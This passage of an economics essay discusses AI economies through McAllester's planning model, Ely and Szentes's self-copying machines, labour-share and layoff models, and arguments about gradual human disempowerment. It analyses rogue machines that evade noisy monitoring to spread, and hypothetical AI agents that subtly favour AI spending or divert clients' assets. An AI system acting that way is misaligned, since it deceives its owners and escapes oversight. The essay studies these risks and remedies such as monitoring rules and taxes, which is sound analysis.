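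Suppose instead that computing does nothing for harvests, but AI systems have their own money and bid for computing for their own use. At $1.20 a unit, a plot earns $6 from computing, the same as from wheat. If the AI systems bid more, some land switches from wheat to computing. At $1.50, a plot earns $7.50 from computing, so bread must sell for $3.75 a loaf to keep any land in wheat. People can then buy only 160 loaves with their $600, and 20 plots switch to computing.

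| | Loaves | Price of a loaf | Value of a plot | Value of a unit of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing has no use | 200 | $3.00 | $6.00 | $0 |
| Computing improves harvests | 250 | $2.40 | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| AI systems bid for computing | 160 | $3.75 | $7.50 | $1.50 |

An agent that turns land into computing compares only the value of the land with the value of the computing. People get more bread in one of the last two rows and less in the other, but the agent breaks even in both, so its accounts don't show the difference. McAllester's model rules out the last row by assuming that only people buy final goods.

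The general result covers any number of goods and processes. Let pᵢ be the price of good i, or zero if consumers don't buy it, and let λᵢ be its shadow price, or zero if they do. (This λ has nothing to do with the café model.) A process such as baking uses some goods and makes others. Its profit per unit of activity is

Σᵢ (pᵢ + λᵢ) × (amount of i it makes − amount of i it uses).

A plan is optimal, in the sense used here, if no small change would make consumption more valuable at current prices. This is true if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use makes zero profit and no unused process would make a positive profit. A planner could calculate these shadow prices for the whole economy, or separate agents could each pursue profit at the same prices. The optimal plan meets the planner's goal and also maximizes each agent's profit.

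Hayek would have agreed with part of this. He wrote that even a single mind with all the data would need a numerical index of value for each scarce resource, because it could not rethink the whole plan after every small change. But he objected to the idea that consumers' valuations alone determine what inputs are worth. An input's value also depends on facts about supply, such as how much wheat a plot yields, which someone has to know. McAllester's model takes these facts as given. They might be easier to gather in a fully automated economy, where machines could record their own inputs and outputs, but purchases would still be needed to reveal what people want.

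### What the model leaves out

The theorem gives a test for recognising an optimal plan but not a method for reaching one. McAllester expects a real system to improve production step by step, remeasuring prices as it goes, but does not show that this would work. A plan can also pass the test without being the best one. For example, if no shop sells flour, the planner gives it no consumer price, so the data would miss people who might pay $4 a bag to bake at home. The model also assumes that every process can run at any scale with the same ratio of inputs to output, so it leaves out fixed costs such as heating the village oven.

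Giving the planner the wrong target could also be dangerous. The theorem counts each extra loaf as a gain of $3, its current price. If the planner maximised total sales instead, it would have no reason to prefer making 200 loaves to making 100, since either would bring in $600. If people were willing to spend more in total when bread was scarce, it would gain by making less, as a monopolist does. McAllester warns that an automated economy would need to keep following the value of extra consumption as it changed.

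McAllester also sets fairness aside. A person who has $300 of the $600 gets half the bread, and the plan still counts as optimal. McAllester suggests that prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income, although the sick would still need more than the healthy.

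## When machines favour making more machines

McAllester's automated economy serves people because nobody else buys final goods. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, keep that assumption and still find that human consumption can fall to zero. In their model, people own all the firms and electricity, and AI systems own nothing. But machines make the next generation of machines, and buyers can't see exactly how a machine will divide its output between consumer goods and copies of itself.

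The paper first appeared in 2023, and the latest version seems to be from January 2024. It does not appear in *Szentes, Balázs*, a March 2026 publication list from LSE.

### Goods or copies

Each machine in the model uses electricity to make consumer goods or new machines. Its software contains a number, h. The machine first makes up to h copies of itself, including the software, and any output left over becomes consumer goods. The owner decides how much electricity the machine gets and can unplug it, but nobody can change h. Machines last for only one round of production, so they all have to be replaced each round.

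Ely and Szentes leave open how much a given number of machines can produce. As an illustration, suppose output is 4HE/(H + E), where H is the number of machines and E the amount of electricity, both in thousands. The supply of electricity stays at E = 1. People get what is left after replacing the machines:

consumption = 4H/(H + 1) − H.

| Machines (thousands) | Output | Output that replaces machines | Left for people |
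| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

The best plan has 1,000 machines, and people get half the output. Beyond that, an extra machine adds less output than is needed to replace it. With 3,000 machines, each gets so little electricity that it produces only enough to replace itself, which leaves nothing for people. Output is still 50 per cent higher than under the best plan, so a statistician using the old prices would report strong growth.

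Under the best plan, people earn 1 from selling electricity and spend it on the goods. In the worst outcome, electricity no longer helps make anything people want, so its price is zero. People still own everything but earn no income from it.

### Transparent and opaque software

Suppose the economy starts with the best plan. Each ordinary machine uses $1 of electricity to produce $1 of goods and one copy of itself, also worth $1. Then a software error creates a few rogue machines that each make 1.1 copies but only 90 cents of goods.

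If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay for rogue copies. Someone running a rogue machine might then spend $1 on electricity and earn 90 cents, so she would unplug it. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these make the efficient outcome stable, meaning no rogue type can spread faster than ordinary machines.

But transparency doesn't guarantee such prices. If buyers pay $1 for any machine, the rogue's owner earns 90 cents from goods and $1.10 from copies, the same $2 as other owners, so she has no reason to unplug it and the rogues multiply. These prices also satisfy the paper's definition of an equilibrium. They resemble a bubble, because buying a rogue for $1 makes sense only if the next buyer will pay $1 for its copies.

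If the software is completely opaque, all machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. The number of rogues then grows by 10 per cent a round, while ordinary machines only replace themselves. After 48 rounds, one rogue has nearly a hundred descendants.

The worst outcome, in which machines make only copies of themselves, is stable. Each machine could make up to four copies with enough electricity, but it has enough for only one. A machine that made some goods would leave less than one copy of itself, so its line would die out. Owners can't restore consumption by giving more electricity to fewer machines, because those machines would make more copies.

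The theorem identifies which outcomes are stable, but does not describe how an economy moves between them. Suppose owners can scrap surplus machines for free, and a small error leads every machine to make 1.01 copies. In the illustration, consumption falls by only about 1 per cent, because owners scrap the extra copies. But a version that makes 1.02 copies can then spread, followed by versions that make still more. Consumption falls to 0.34 when every machine makes two copies, and to zero when every machine makes four. Ely and Szentes say that free scrapping leaves their result qualitatively the same. That holds here too, although reaching zero takes a long series of errors, and people would have time to notice.

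The first welfare theorem fails in the opaque economy much as it does with diluted olive oil, because buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Unlike diluted oil, though, bad products in the opaque economy can make more bad products.

### Hiding in the noise

Ely and Szentes consider a middle case the most realistic. Buyers see a reading of how many copies a machine made, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. Ordinary machines make one copy, so their readings fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Buyers treat any machine with a reading in this range as ordinary.

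A rogue that makes slightly more than one copy has a reading of h + X. It passes as ordinary if this is no more than 1 + a, which means that X is no more than 1 + a − h. Let G(x) be the chance that the error is at most x. The rogue then passes with probability G(1 + a − h). Now assume the worst for the rogue, that owners destroy all its copies whenever the reading is too high. On average it still leaves

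h × G(1 + a − h)

copies that pass as ordinary. If this is greater than 1, the rogue spreads and the efficient outcome is unstable.

Suppose a = 0.1 and small errors are more common than large ones, with a probability density that peaks at zero and falls in a straight line to zero at −0.1 and 0.1. A rogue that makes 1.01 copies exceeds the normal range only if the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5 per cent of the time, so its growth factor is at least 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005 per generation.

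In general, a rogue that makes a fraction δ more copies than an ordinary machine gains δ in growth. Its risk of detection is roughly δ × g(a), where g(a) is the density of the error at the edge of its range. If the density fades to zero there, a rogue with a small enough δ gains more from extra copies than it loses from detection. With more precise readings, rogues can still succeed, but they have to be closer to ordinary. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless monitoring is perfect, the only stable outcome is that people consume nothing.

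### How much depends on the noise

The proof requires g(a) to be less than 1. Ely and Szentes get this by assuming that the errors have a continuous density, which must therefore fall to zero at the edge. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely instead, the same rogue exceeds the normal range 5 per cent of the time. The bound is then 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so the proof fails. If owners also unplug every machine with a reading above the normal range, 0.96 is the rogue's actual growth factor, so it dies out and the efficient outcome is stable. With uniform errors, precision does matter, because the bound rises above 1 only if a is greater than 0.5. Hadfield and Koh summarise the result without mentioning this condition.

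Most measurement errors probably do fade out, so uniform noise is not a strong objection by itself. How buyers interpret the readings is a more serious problem. If errors follow a bell curve, any reading is possible, so buyers in the model would treat a machine with a reading of 3 as ordinary, even if errors rarely exceed 0.001. They are certain that all machines are ordinary, so no reading can change their minds. A buyer who thought that even one machine in a million might be a rogue would be suspicious of that reading.

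Suspicion alone might not protect the economy from a rogue machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself, because its owner loses at most 1 per cent of the machine's value. With the triangular errors, a rule that owners must scrap the copies whenever the reading is above 1.095 would protect it. Machines that make 1.005 copies would lose about one batch in 200 and just replace themselves. Machines that make 1.015 copies would lose one batch in 50, and their numbers would shrink by about 0.5 per cent a generation. The numbers of those that make exactly one copy would also shrink slightly. The rule would keep machines close to the efficient type and reduce people's consumption by about half a per cent. If readings were ten times as precise, the reduction would be about a hundred times smaller.

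Precise monitoring is therefore valuable if someone enforces a rule. A buyer who is sure that all machines are ordinary has no reason to follow the rule voluntarily, so the enforcer would probably be a regulator.

More precise readings also slow the spread of rogues. A rogue that grows by 0.5 per cent a generation needs about 930 generations to multiply a hundredfold. If readings were ten times as precise, a rogue growing at the fastest rate that the proof guarantees would need about 92,000. Rogues would spread faster if owners kept some of the copies with high readings. How much these differences matter depends on whether a generation lasts a year, as it might for a robot factory, or an hour.

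### Copying errors and repairs

Every copy in the model has the same h as the machine that made it, so even a tiny advantage builds up. If each machine instead passed on only half its excess over one copy, a machine that makes 1.01 copies would have descendants that make 1.005, 1.0025 and so on. Even if nobody caught them, the family would end up only about 2 per cent larger than an ordinary one.

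Exact copying would also make rogues easier to find. Developers can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, which anyone can use to confirm that a copy matches the tested original without understanding how the software works. This would catch the accidental errors that Ely and Szentes describe, but not a fault in a new version, which is supposed to differ from the old one. Their argument therefore seems more relevant to how companies choose between versions of AI than to copying errors.

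Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggested three changes to the model soon after the paper came out. One was to drop constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. That might limit the damage, but it would not obviously stop an invasion from starting, because a rogue can replace ordinary machines without increasing the total. Another was to consider machines that multiply at the expense of other machines rather than people. Such machines could spread without reducing consumption.

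The third suggestion was to allow better contracts, because the only thing people can do in the model is destroy a rogue they have detected. A contract with the machine would achieve little here, since its software follows a fixed number and does not respond to payment. A contract with the seller could help more, because a buyer could hold back part of the price until she had seen what the machine produced.

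A factory could also install the same software on a whole batch and test 400 machines, so that errors in individual readings largely cancel out. With the triangular noise, the average would typically be off by only 0.002, which is small enough to detect machines that make 1.01 copies. Smaller faults would take larger samples to detect, but they would also spread more slowly.

Ely and Szentes also rule out redesign by assuming that people can't modify the software, which is a strong assumption for an economy that once produced the right machines. Suppose every machine has come to make two copies and consumption is down to 0.34. At the prices in the illustration, someone who managed to build one machine of the original type would make a profit of about $1 a round, while everyone else broke even. She wouldn't have to convince buyers that her machine was better, because she could sell the goods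 and keep the copy.

Consumers are passive too. They sell electricity at the market price, spend what they earn and do nothing else, even when the price is zero and they have no food. Real people would protest, pass laws or refuse to supply electricity to firms that delivered no goods. They would also meet less resistance than anti-pollution campaigners usually do, because nobody in the model profits from the worst outcome. AI systems could profit from it if they owned assets.

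The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would give AI systems drives such as self-preservation. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that this argument is not compelling as it stands, because evolution is less Darwinian when people direct it. For example, a farmer who breeds from her calmest cows gets calmer cows, even if calmness would not have helped them survive in the wild.

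The reply only partly answers Ely and Szentes. They do not assume that AI competes with people or has any drives. Their rogue machines spread because the fault is too small for buyers to see, and a breeder can't select against a trait she can't see. Breeders also sometimes choose badly, as they did when they bred pugs for flat faces that make it hard for the dogs to breathe.

### What could play the part of copying

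Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), which describes a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, explains that evolution needs only information that replicates and some source of variation, so it can occur without living things. Ely and Szentes mention robots that build robots as a literal example, and AI that helps train other AI as one that already exists.

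Training can pass on unintended traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model also came to prefer owls, but the effect disappeared when the two were built on different underlying models. This is some evidence that models can inherit hidden traits, although a liking for owls does not make a model more likely to train successors.

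A trait that helped AI systems spread would probably have to work through business decisions. Suppose a company asks an AI agent how to divide its budget between staff, equipment and AI services. An agent that slightly favoured AI services would bring in more AI, perhaps including more copies of itself, and the company might not notice a lean of 1 per cent. The agents in the mock shop favoured some products over others without being asked to, so such a lean is possible. But the company's staff would also choose which agent to use next year, and they might choose on price.

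Anthropic already uses most of its computing for purposes other than serving customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at most 27 per cent of that went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, the customers' share was at most 44 per cent. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

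The falling share isn't enough to show that machines are crowding out goods, because even the best plan in the illustration uses half of all output to make machines. Anthropic's revenue also grew 14-fold over the same year, to $16.3 billion for the half-year. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A company that expects its next product to sell has good reason to invest heavily in it. The competitive pressure that Mowshowitz describes fits the model better, because it could push all the companies to spend more on building AI than any of them would choose alone. Even then, people at these companies decide how much to spend and can see the cost.

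### What data-centre spending shows

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, most of it on AI. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that capital spending by nine American and Chinese companies will reach $957 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027.

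The obvious explanation is that managers expect customers to pay for the computing. Amazon told investors its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Meta said its Muse models are expensive to run, but it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Both companies are forecasting human demand, though their forecasts may be wrong.

Much of the current demand comes from businesses. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and much of its growth comes from software writing and office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In McAllester's terms, a data centre that serves these firms has only a shadow price, so its value depends on what consumers will eventually pay. Many firms are still spending on AI in the hope of a later return. In a survey described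 in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), none of the 180 technology executives at large American companies planned to cut their AI budget, although many expected to wait years for it to pay off.

Some demand also circulates among AI companies. Hindustan Times notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude. Deals like these can make demand look larger than final buyers justify, but so can deals in any investment boom. Internet companies overinvested during the 1990s boom without AI. According to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*, AI-related capital spending in the United States has grown by about 1.2 per cent of GDP since early 2020, compared with about 1.5 per cent over the same stretch of the internet boom.

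If machines were displacing consumption, as in the model's worst outcome, consumer spending should be falling or at least stagnating. Instead, The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2 per cent in the third quarter and still makes up more than two-thirds of the American economy. Business spending on equipment grew much faster, at 21.8 per cent. The growth in consumer spending is less reassuring than it looks, because richer households account for most of it and many people are saving less.

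There are better signs that AI is displacing other investment. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* points to shortages of construction workers and to computer prices, which rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent after falling for decades. Construction of business premises other than data centres has been shrinking since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 per cent rate in the third quarter, which Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes to high mortgage rates. Borrowing for AI may have helped to raise those rates, though The National Memo says it is probably not the main reason they rose. If the data centres prove useful, people will get something in return for the homes and offices that builders did not build. If the data centres don't prove useful, people will have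 lost out, but an ordinary forecasting mistake could explain the loss.

Investors also provide a check that the opaque economy lacks. They can't read the software any better than Ely and Szentes's buyers can, but they can compare what a data centre costs with what it earns. PYMNTS found that the four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, so the others had to use reserves or raise money. In a November Bank of America survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months, and only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase capital spending.

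The spending so far looks like ordinary investment, and perhaps too much of it. Evidence for the model would have to show that AI systems themselves were pushing spending up. Researchers could look for this by giving human managers and AI agents the same sales figures and comparing how much computing they order. If the agents ordered more, the size of the difference would matter. Owners would soon notice an agent that ordered twice as much as they needed, but one that ordered 1 per cent too much could easily go unnoticed for years.

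## Who holds the money once AI does the work

An AI agent that wastes 1 per cent of a firm's budget costs the owner very little, but an employee it replaces loses her whole wage. Most households don't own enough to live on without wages, so AI could take away their purchasing power even if every buying agent chose well and every price reflected scarcity.

### Where households get their money

American households received about $25 trillion in 2024, according to the US national accounts. Pay and benefits from employers made up about $15 trillion. Government transfers, such as pensions and health cover, added $4.5 trillion, interest and dividends $4 trillion, and self-employment and rent $3 trillion. (These add up to more than $25 trillion because the accounts then subtract social insurance contributions.)

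Consumer spending makes up a little over two-thirds of the American economy. Estimates of the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, vary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 60 per cent and says it has been remarkably stable for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts only businesses outside farming, put it at about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

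A fall in the labour share doesn't have to reduce consumption, because households can also spend dividends and transfers. But dividends go mostly to the rich, and taxes on pay finance most transfers. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on work. If AI took over most jobs, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed its help, unless it taxed something else.

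### Wages when machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) predicts that labour's share of income will eventually fall to zero. His main assumptions are that AI will be able to do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

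Suppose an AI system needs 10 units of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could produce $4 worth of goods elsewhere. No firm will pay the accountant more than $40 an hour, because it could use $40 worth of compute instead. But firms will compete to pay her up to $40, because hiring her frees the compute for other uses. She still earns a wage, but it no longer rises as the economy grows.

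In the simplest version of the model, total output is

A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to do everything people do, and A is what one unit of compute produces. Labour's share is H / (Q + H). If H is 300 and Q is 100, workers get 75 per cent of all income. Once Q reaches 10,000, they get 2.9 per cent, although nobody's wage has fallen.

People may keep some jobs. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for growth to continue, as energy production does, and "supplementary" if it doesn't, as with hospitality or crafts. AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, but firms may leave some supplementary work to people. The labour share still falls, because people keep this work only while they do it for less than the compute would cost.

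The fall in the labour share could take decades. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. On the lower estimate, compute would have to grow 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains. If it doubled every year, that would take about 16 years, or 23 on the higher estimate. Even then, labour's share could be as high as half. These timings are very rough, since a brain's speed is a poor guide to how much compute a person's job takes.

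Restrepo also proves that total wages will not fall below their level before AI, assuming that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If wages did fall below that level, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce and earn what they did before. In practice, they would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. In Coles and Hammond's farming district, where land was the scarce input, the wage fell to zero once everyone survived to look for work. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land.

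A total can also hide large individual losses. If compute is the limiting factor, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better software, a new program can replace a whole occupation at once. When it takes over the last task those workers still did, their pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute needed to do their work.

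### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Restrepo assumes that markets put everyone's labour to its best use. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how competing firms could instead automate more than is good even for themselves.

Suppose seven firms in one industry each pay their workers $100 a day, and an AI system can do a worker's job for $30. A worker who loses her job replaces 30 per cent of her pay through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $70. She spends half her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that laid her off saves $70 but bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or $5, while its competitors bear the other $30.

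A firm gains s − ℓ/N by automating a job, where s is the saving, ℓ the lost sales and N the number of firms. The firms as a group gain only s − ℓ. If the cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 a day for the hardest, each firm will automate the 65 per cent of its jobs where that cost is below $65. If the firms could decide together, they would stop at 35 per cent.

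Both workers and owners lose from the extra layoffs. Averaged over all the original jobs, the firms' gain from automation drops from $6.13 a day to $1.63, and the workers' loss grows from $24.50 to $45.50. A firm can't protect itself by automating less, because it would still lose sales through its rivals' layoffs and would give up its own savings. Competition makes the problem worse, since a monopolist would bear the whole $35 loss and stop automating at 35 per cent.

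The model probably overstates the damage. The industry sells as many goods as before at a lower price, so customers save what the firms lose in revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure profits and wages in money, which leaves out this saving. Their basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. They report that the problem remains when owners spend some of their profits there, but money that leaves the industry still goes elsewhere in the economy, so a baker's lost wage might pay for a yacht or a data centre. The model therefore seems better at explaining why some industries could lose their customers than at showing that spending across the economy would collapse.

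### When the customer wants a person

The economist Alex Imas expects people to keep earning money from work that others want a human to do. In *What Will Be Scarce?*, he argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, spending and jobs will move to a "relational sector". He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this covers goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having been involved. He expects the shift mainly because people buy different things as they get richer. Americans moved from farms to factories and offices partly because a family that can afford enough food spends its next dollar on something else.

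Restrepo mostly rejects this argument. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI with the skills of the world's best therapists were available at any hour. He thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. That seems right for a patient who mainly wants to get better. But if a couple want their friend to play the violin at their wedding, a machine can't take the friend's place, however much compute it has. Restrepo's assumption that AI can do all work fails for services like this, and wages for them can rise with customers' incomes.

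How much people would spend on such services is uncertain. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* describes an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz in which people would pay about twice as much for an identical product after learning that some others, picked at random, could not buy it. In follow-up work with Graelin Mandel, this premium shrank a lot if AI had helped make the product, because people thought AI could easily make more. These results show that people value exclusivity, but they don't necessarily show that people want contact with a person, since a company could also make a machine-made print exclusive by limiting it to a hundred copies. And if sellers can pass off AI work as handmade, buyers will pay less for everything sold as handmade, as they did for olive oil whose quality they couldn't judge.

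Even if people strongly preferred services performed by humans, workers would still depend on other people's income. Suppose half of consumer spending goes to these services, but people consume only 60 per cent of total income and the rest pays for machines that other machines build. Labour then gets 30 per cent of income. Sen's barber can't live on cutting other barbers' hair. He has to buy food from someone who owns land or machines, so he needs customers who own them too.

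### Growth that no longer needs workers

Workers' savings also fund part of the investment that replaces them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) asks when automation could continue without this money. Automation reaches that point, which the paper calls "automation breakaway", when the savings of people who own capital and AI cover the cost of further automation.

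Suppose total income is 100. Workers get 60 and save 10 per cent of it, or 6. Owners get 40 and save 30 per cent, or 12. If a round of automation costs 15, at least 3 must come from workers' savings. Now suppose that round cuts workers' income to 45 and raises owners' income to 53. Total income falls to 98, but owners now save 15.9, enough to pay for another round at the same cost on their own. Automation can therefore let owners finance more automation without workers' savings, even when it makes the economy slightly less productive, because it moves income to people who save more.

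Kulveit and colleagues think markets serve people today largely because firms need them as workers and customers. If AI does the work and makes more of the decisions, they expect people to lose influence in one of two ways. In the first, relative disempowerment, people may be at least as well off as today but control a shrinking share of the economy. Growth looks impressive, but more and more of it goes into computing for purposes no person cares about.

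Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, as they did for land in the example based on McAllester's model. Firms might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Things that depend mostly on ideas, such as entertainment and medicines, could still be very cheap.

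Some people don't see relative disempowerment as a loss. One reader of the paper pointed out that aristocrats lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution without necessarily becoming poorer, while most other people gained. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, humans could similarly lose relative power while AI systems gain. Kulveit and colleagues accept that quality of life might not fall, but argue that humanity would lose the ability to use the economy's resources for its own purposes. Whether this is bad depends partly on whether AI systems can benefit from what they buy, which nobody knows.

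### The reply that people will still own the capital

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that people may no longer earn wages. But people own the companies, land and data centres, he argues, so if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to human owners. Capable AI could invest the money for them, as fund managers do now.

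Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead AI systems to own assets. An owner who wants to make as much money as possible can let an AI run the business with no supervision and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, their pay might fall close to the cost of running them, since companies could easily make more copies. And if AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

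Davidson expects power to concentrate in a small group of people, and the concentration could be extreme. The bottom half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth. If all income were proportional to wealth and none of it were redistributed, the average household in that half would get a twentieth of the national average. The economy would have to grow twentyfold before that household received what an average household gets today. Consumers would still steer production, but spending would be far more unequal than it is now, and hardly anyone would have enough money to influence what gets produced.

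Davidson's argument also shows less about what the economy makes than it seems to. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines that copy themselves can leave people with nothing to consume even though people own everything, so ownership protects people only if their assets earn something.

### Who enforces ownership

Critics replied that owning shares may not protect people for long. It is hard to know which shares to buy when technology is changing the whole economy, because today's largest companies may not be the ones that grow. Many people also can't buy the shares they want. One reader noted that, at the time of the debate, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

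A more basic objection is that ownership depends on enforcement. Kulveit points out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a government or company. It has value because the state can detect violations and is willing to use force to stop them. Economists usually take this enforcement for granted in their models, but many governments have seized property. A government with AI police and soldiers would need less cooperation from its citizens to do so.

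Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state, so he didn't see why this dependence would matter more when income comes from capital. He is right that it isn't new, but the state's incentives would change. Today a government that ruins its citizens loses their taxes and their work, but it would have less to lose if machines supplied both.

Owners may also lose control while keeping formal ownership. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and kings once had a large say in taxation and spending, but the present king has none. Another reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. One was executed and another deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what could happen. The example supports the claim that formal ownership can outlast control, but not that people would lose control peacefully.

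Shareholders already give up a good deal of control. Someone with a pension rarely knows which companies the fund owns and almost never votes at their meetings. She still receives the returns, which is what Davidson's argument requires. The argument fails only if AI managers keep some of the returns or use them for something their clients don't want.

### How old fortunes could shrink

Suppose AI systems somehow come to hold 1 per cent of all capital. Their holdings grow by 20 per cent a year, and people's holdings grow by 10 per cent. After t years, the ratio of AI-held to human-held capital is

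(1/99) × (1.20/1.10)ᵗ.

The two are equal when t = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.10), or about 53 years.

| Years | AI systems' share of capital | Human-held capital (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 25 | 8% | 11 |
| 53 | 50% | 156 |
| 80 | 91% | 2,048 |
| 106 | 99% | 24,414 |

Nobody steals anything in this example, and people get richer every year. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe a similar economy in which AI respects human property but its share of capital approaches 100 per cent. They note that inequality among people might even fall as the human part of the economy shrinks relative to the AI part.

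The outcome requires AI systems to be able to hold assets and reinvest their earnings, and their capital must grow faster than people's. It could grow faster even if both earned the same return. If capital earns 20 per cent a year and people spend half of that income, their capital grows by 10 per cent, while the capital of AI systems that spend nothing grows by 20 per cent. If people saved three-quarters of that income, AI systems would take 108 years to own half of the capital.

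If AI systems began with 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, they would take only twice as long to reach half, about 106 years. They could get their first 1 per cent without anyone choosing to give it to them. An AI fund manager that diverted 0.1 per cent of its clients' assets to its own purposes each year would hold about 1 per cent of them after a decade. Davidson describes an extreme version in which people can compete only by using AI systems that keep more than 99 per cent of the value they create.

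Growth rates of 10 and 20 per cent are far above what economies achieve today. If human-held capital grew at 2 per cent and AI-held capital at 4 per cent, AI systems would need about 237 years to own half of all capital, which would give governments plenty of time to respond. A tax could also stop the AI share from growing. If AI-held capital earns 20 per cent and the government takes half the earnings, AI-held capital grows at 10 per cent, the same rate as human-held capital, and its share stays at 1 per cent.

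If people owned only 1 per cent of the capital but were 24,414 times richer, they could probably afford plenty of the goods that machines can make in any quantity. They might still be unable to afford enough land, because its supply hardly grows. If everyone spends the same share of their wealth on land, people with 1 per cent of the wealth can afford 1 per cent of the land, so relative disempowerment could become absolute. People who already owned land could refuse to sell, or governments could reserve some of it for growing food, but anyone who had to buy or rent at the market price would struggle to afford enough.

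Kulveit argues that if AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption. The first welfare theorem could then hold in an economy that made very little for people. It would be Pareto efficient for AI systems to get nearly everything, just as it was for the dictator to live off his slaves.

### What the law says about AI ownership

American law doesn't treat an AI system as a person who can own property. Idaho and Utah have laws ruling out legal personhood for AI. Delaware, where many large companies are registered, requires company directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*).

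But a company can own property, and software can increasingly decide what a company does. Wyoming and Tennessee legally recognise organisations governed through software. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing company law might let a business continue under software control with no human members. So AI systems might control substantial wealth before any law lets them own it.

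Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate linking the action to the company. Courts could punish misconduct by taking the company's assets. This should deter its AI managers, whether or not they are conscious, if they need those assets to pursue their goals.

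People would legally own A-corps, but their share of the money could still shrink. A human owner can take the profits out or wind the company up. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let the AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. If well-paid managers worked better, competition could push owners to pay more. In response to the worry about human disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues say that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. They also argue that without A-corps, much of the gain from automation would go to a few AI companies anyway.

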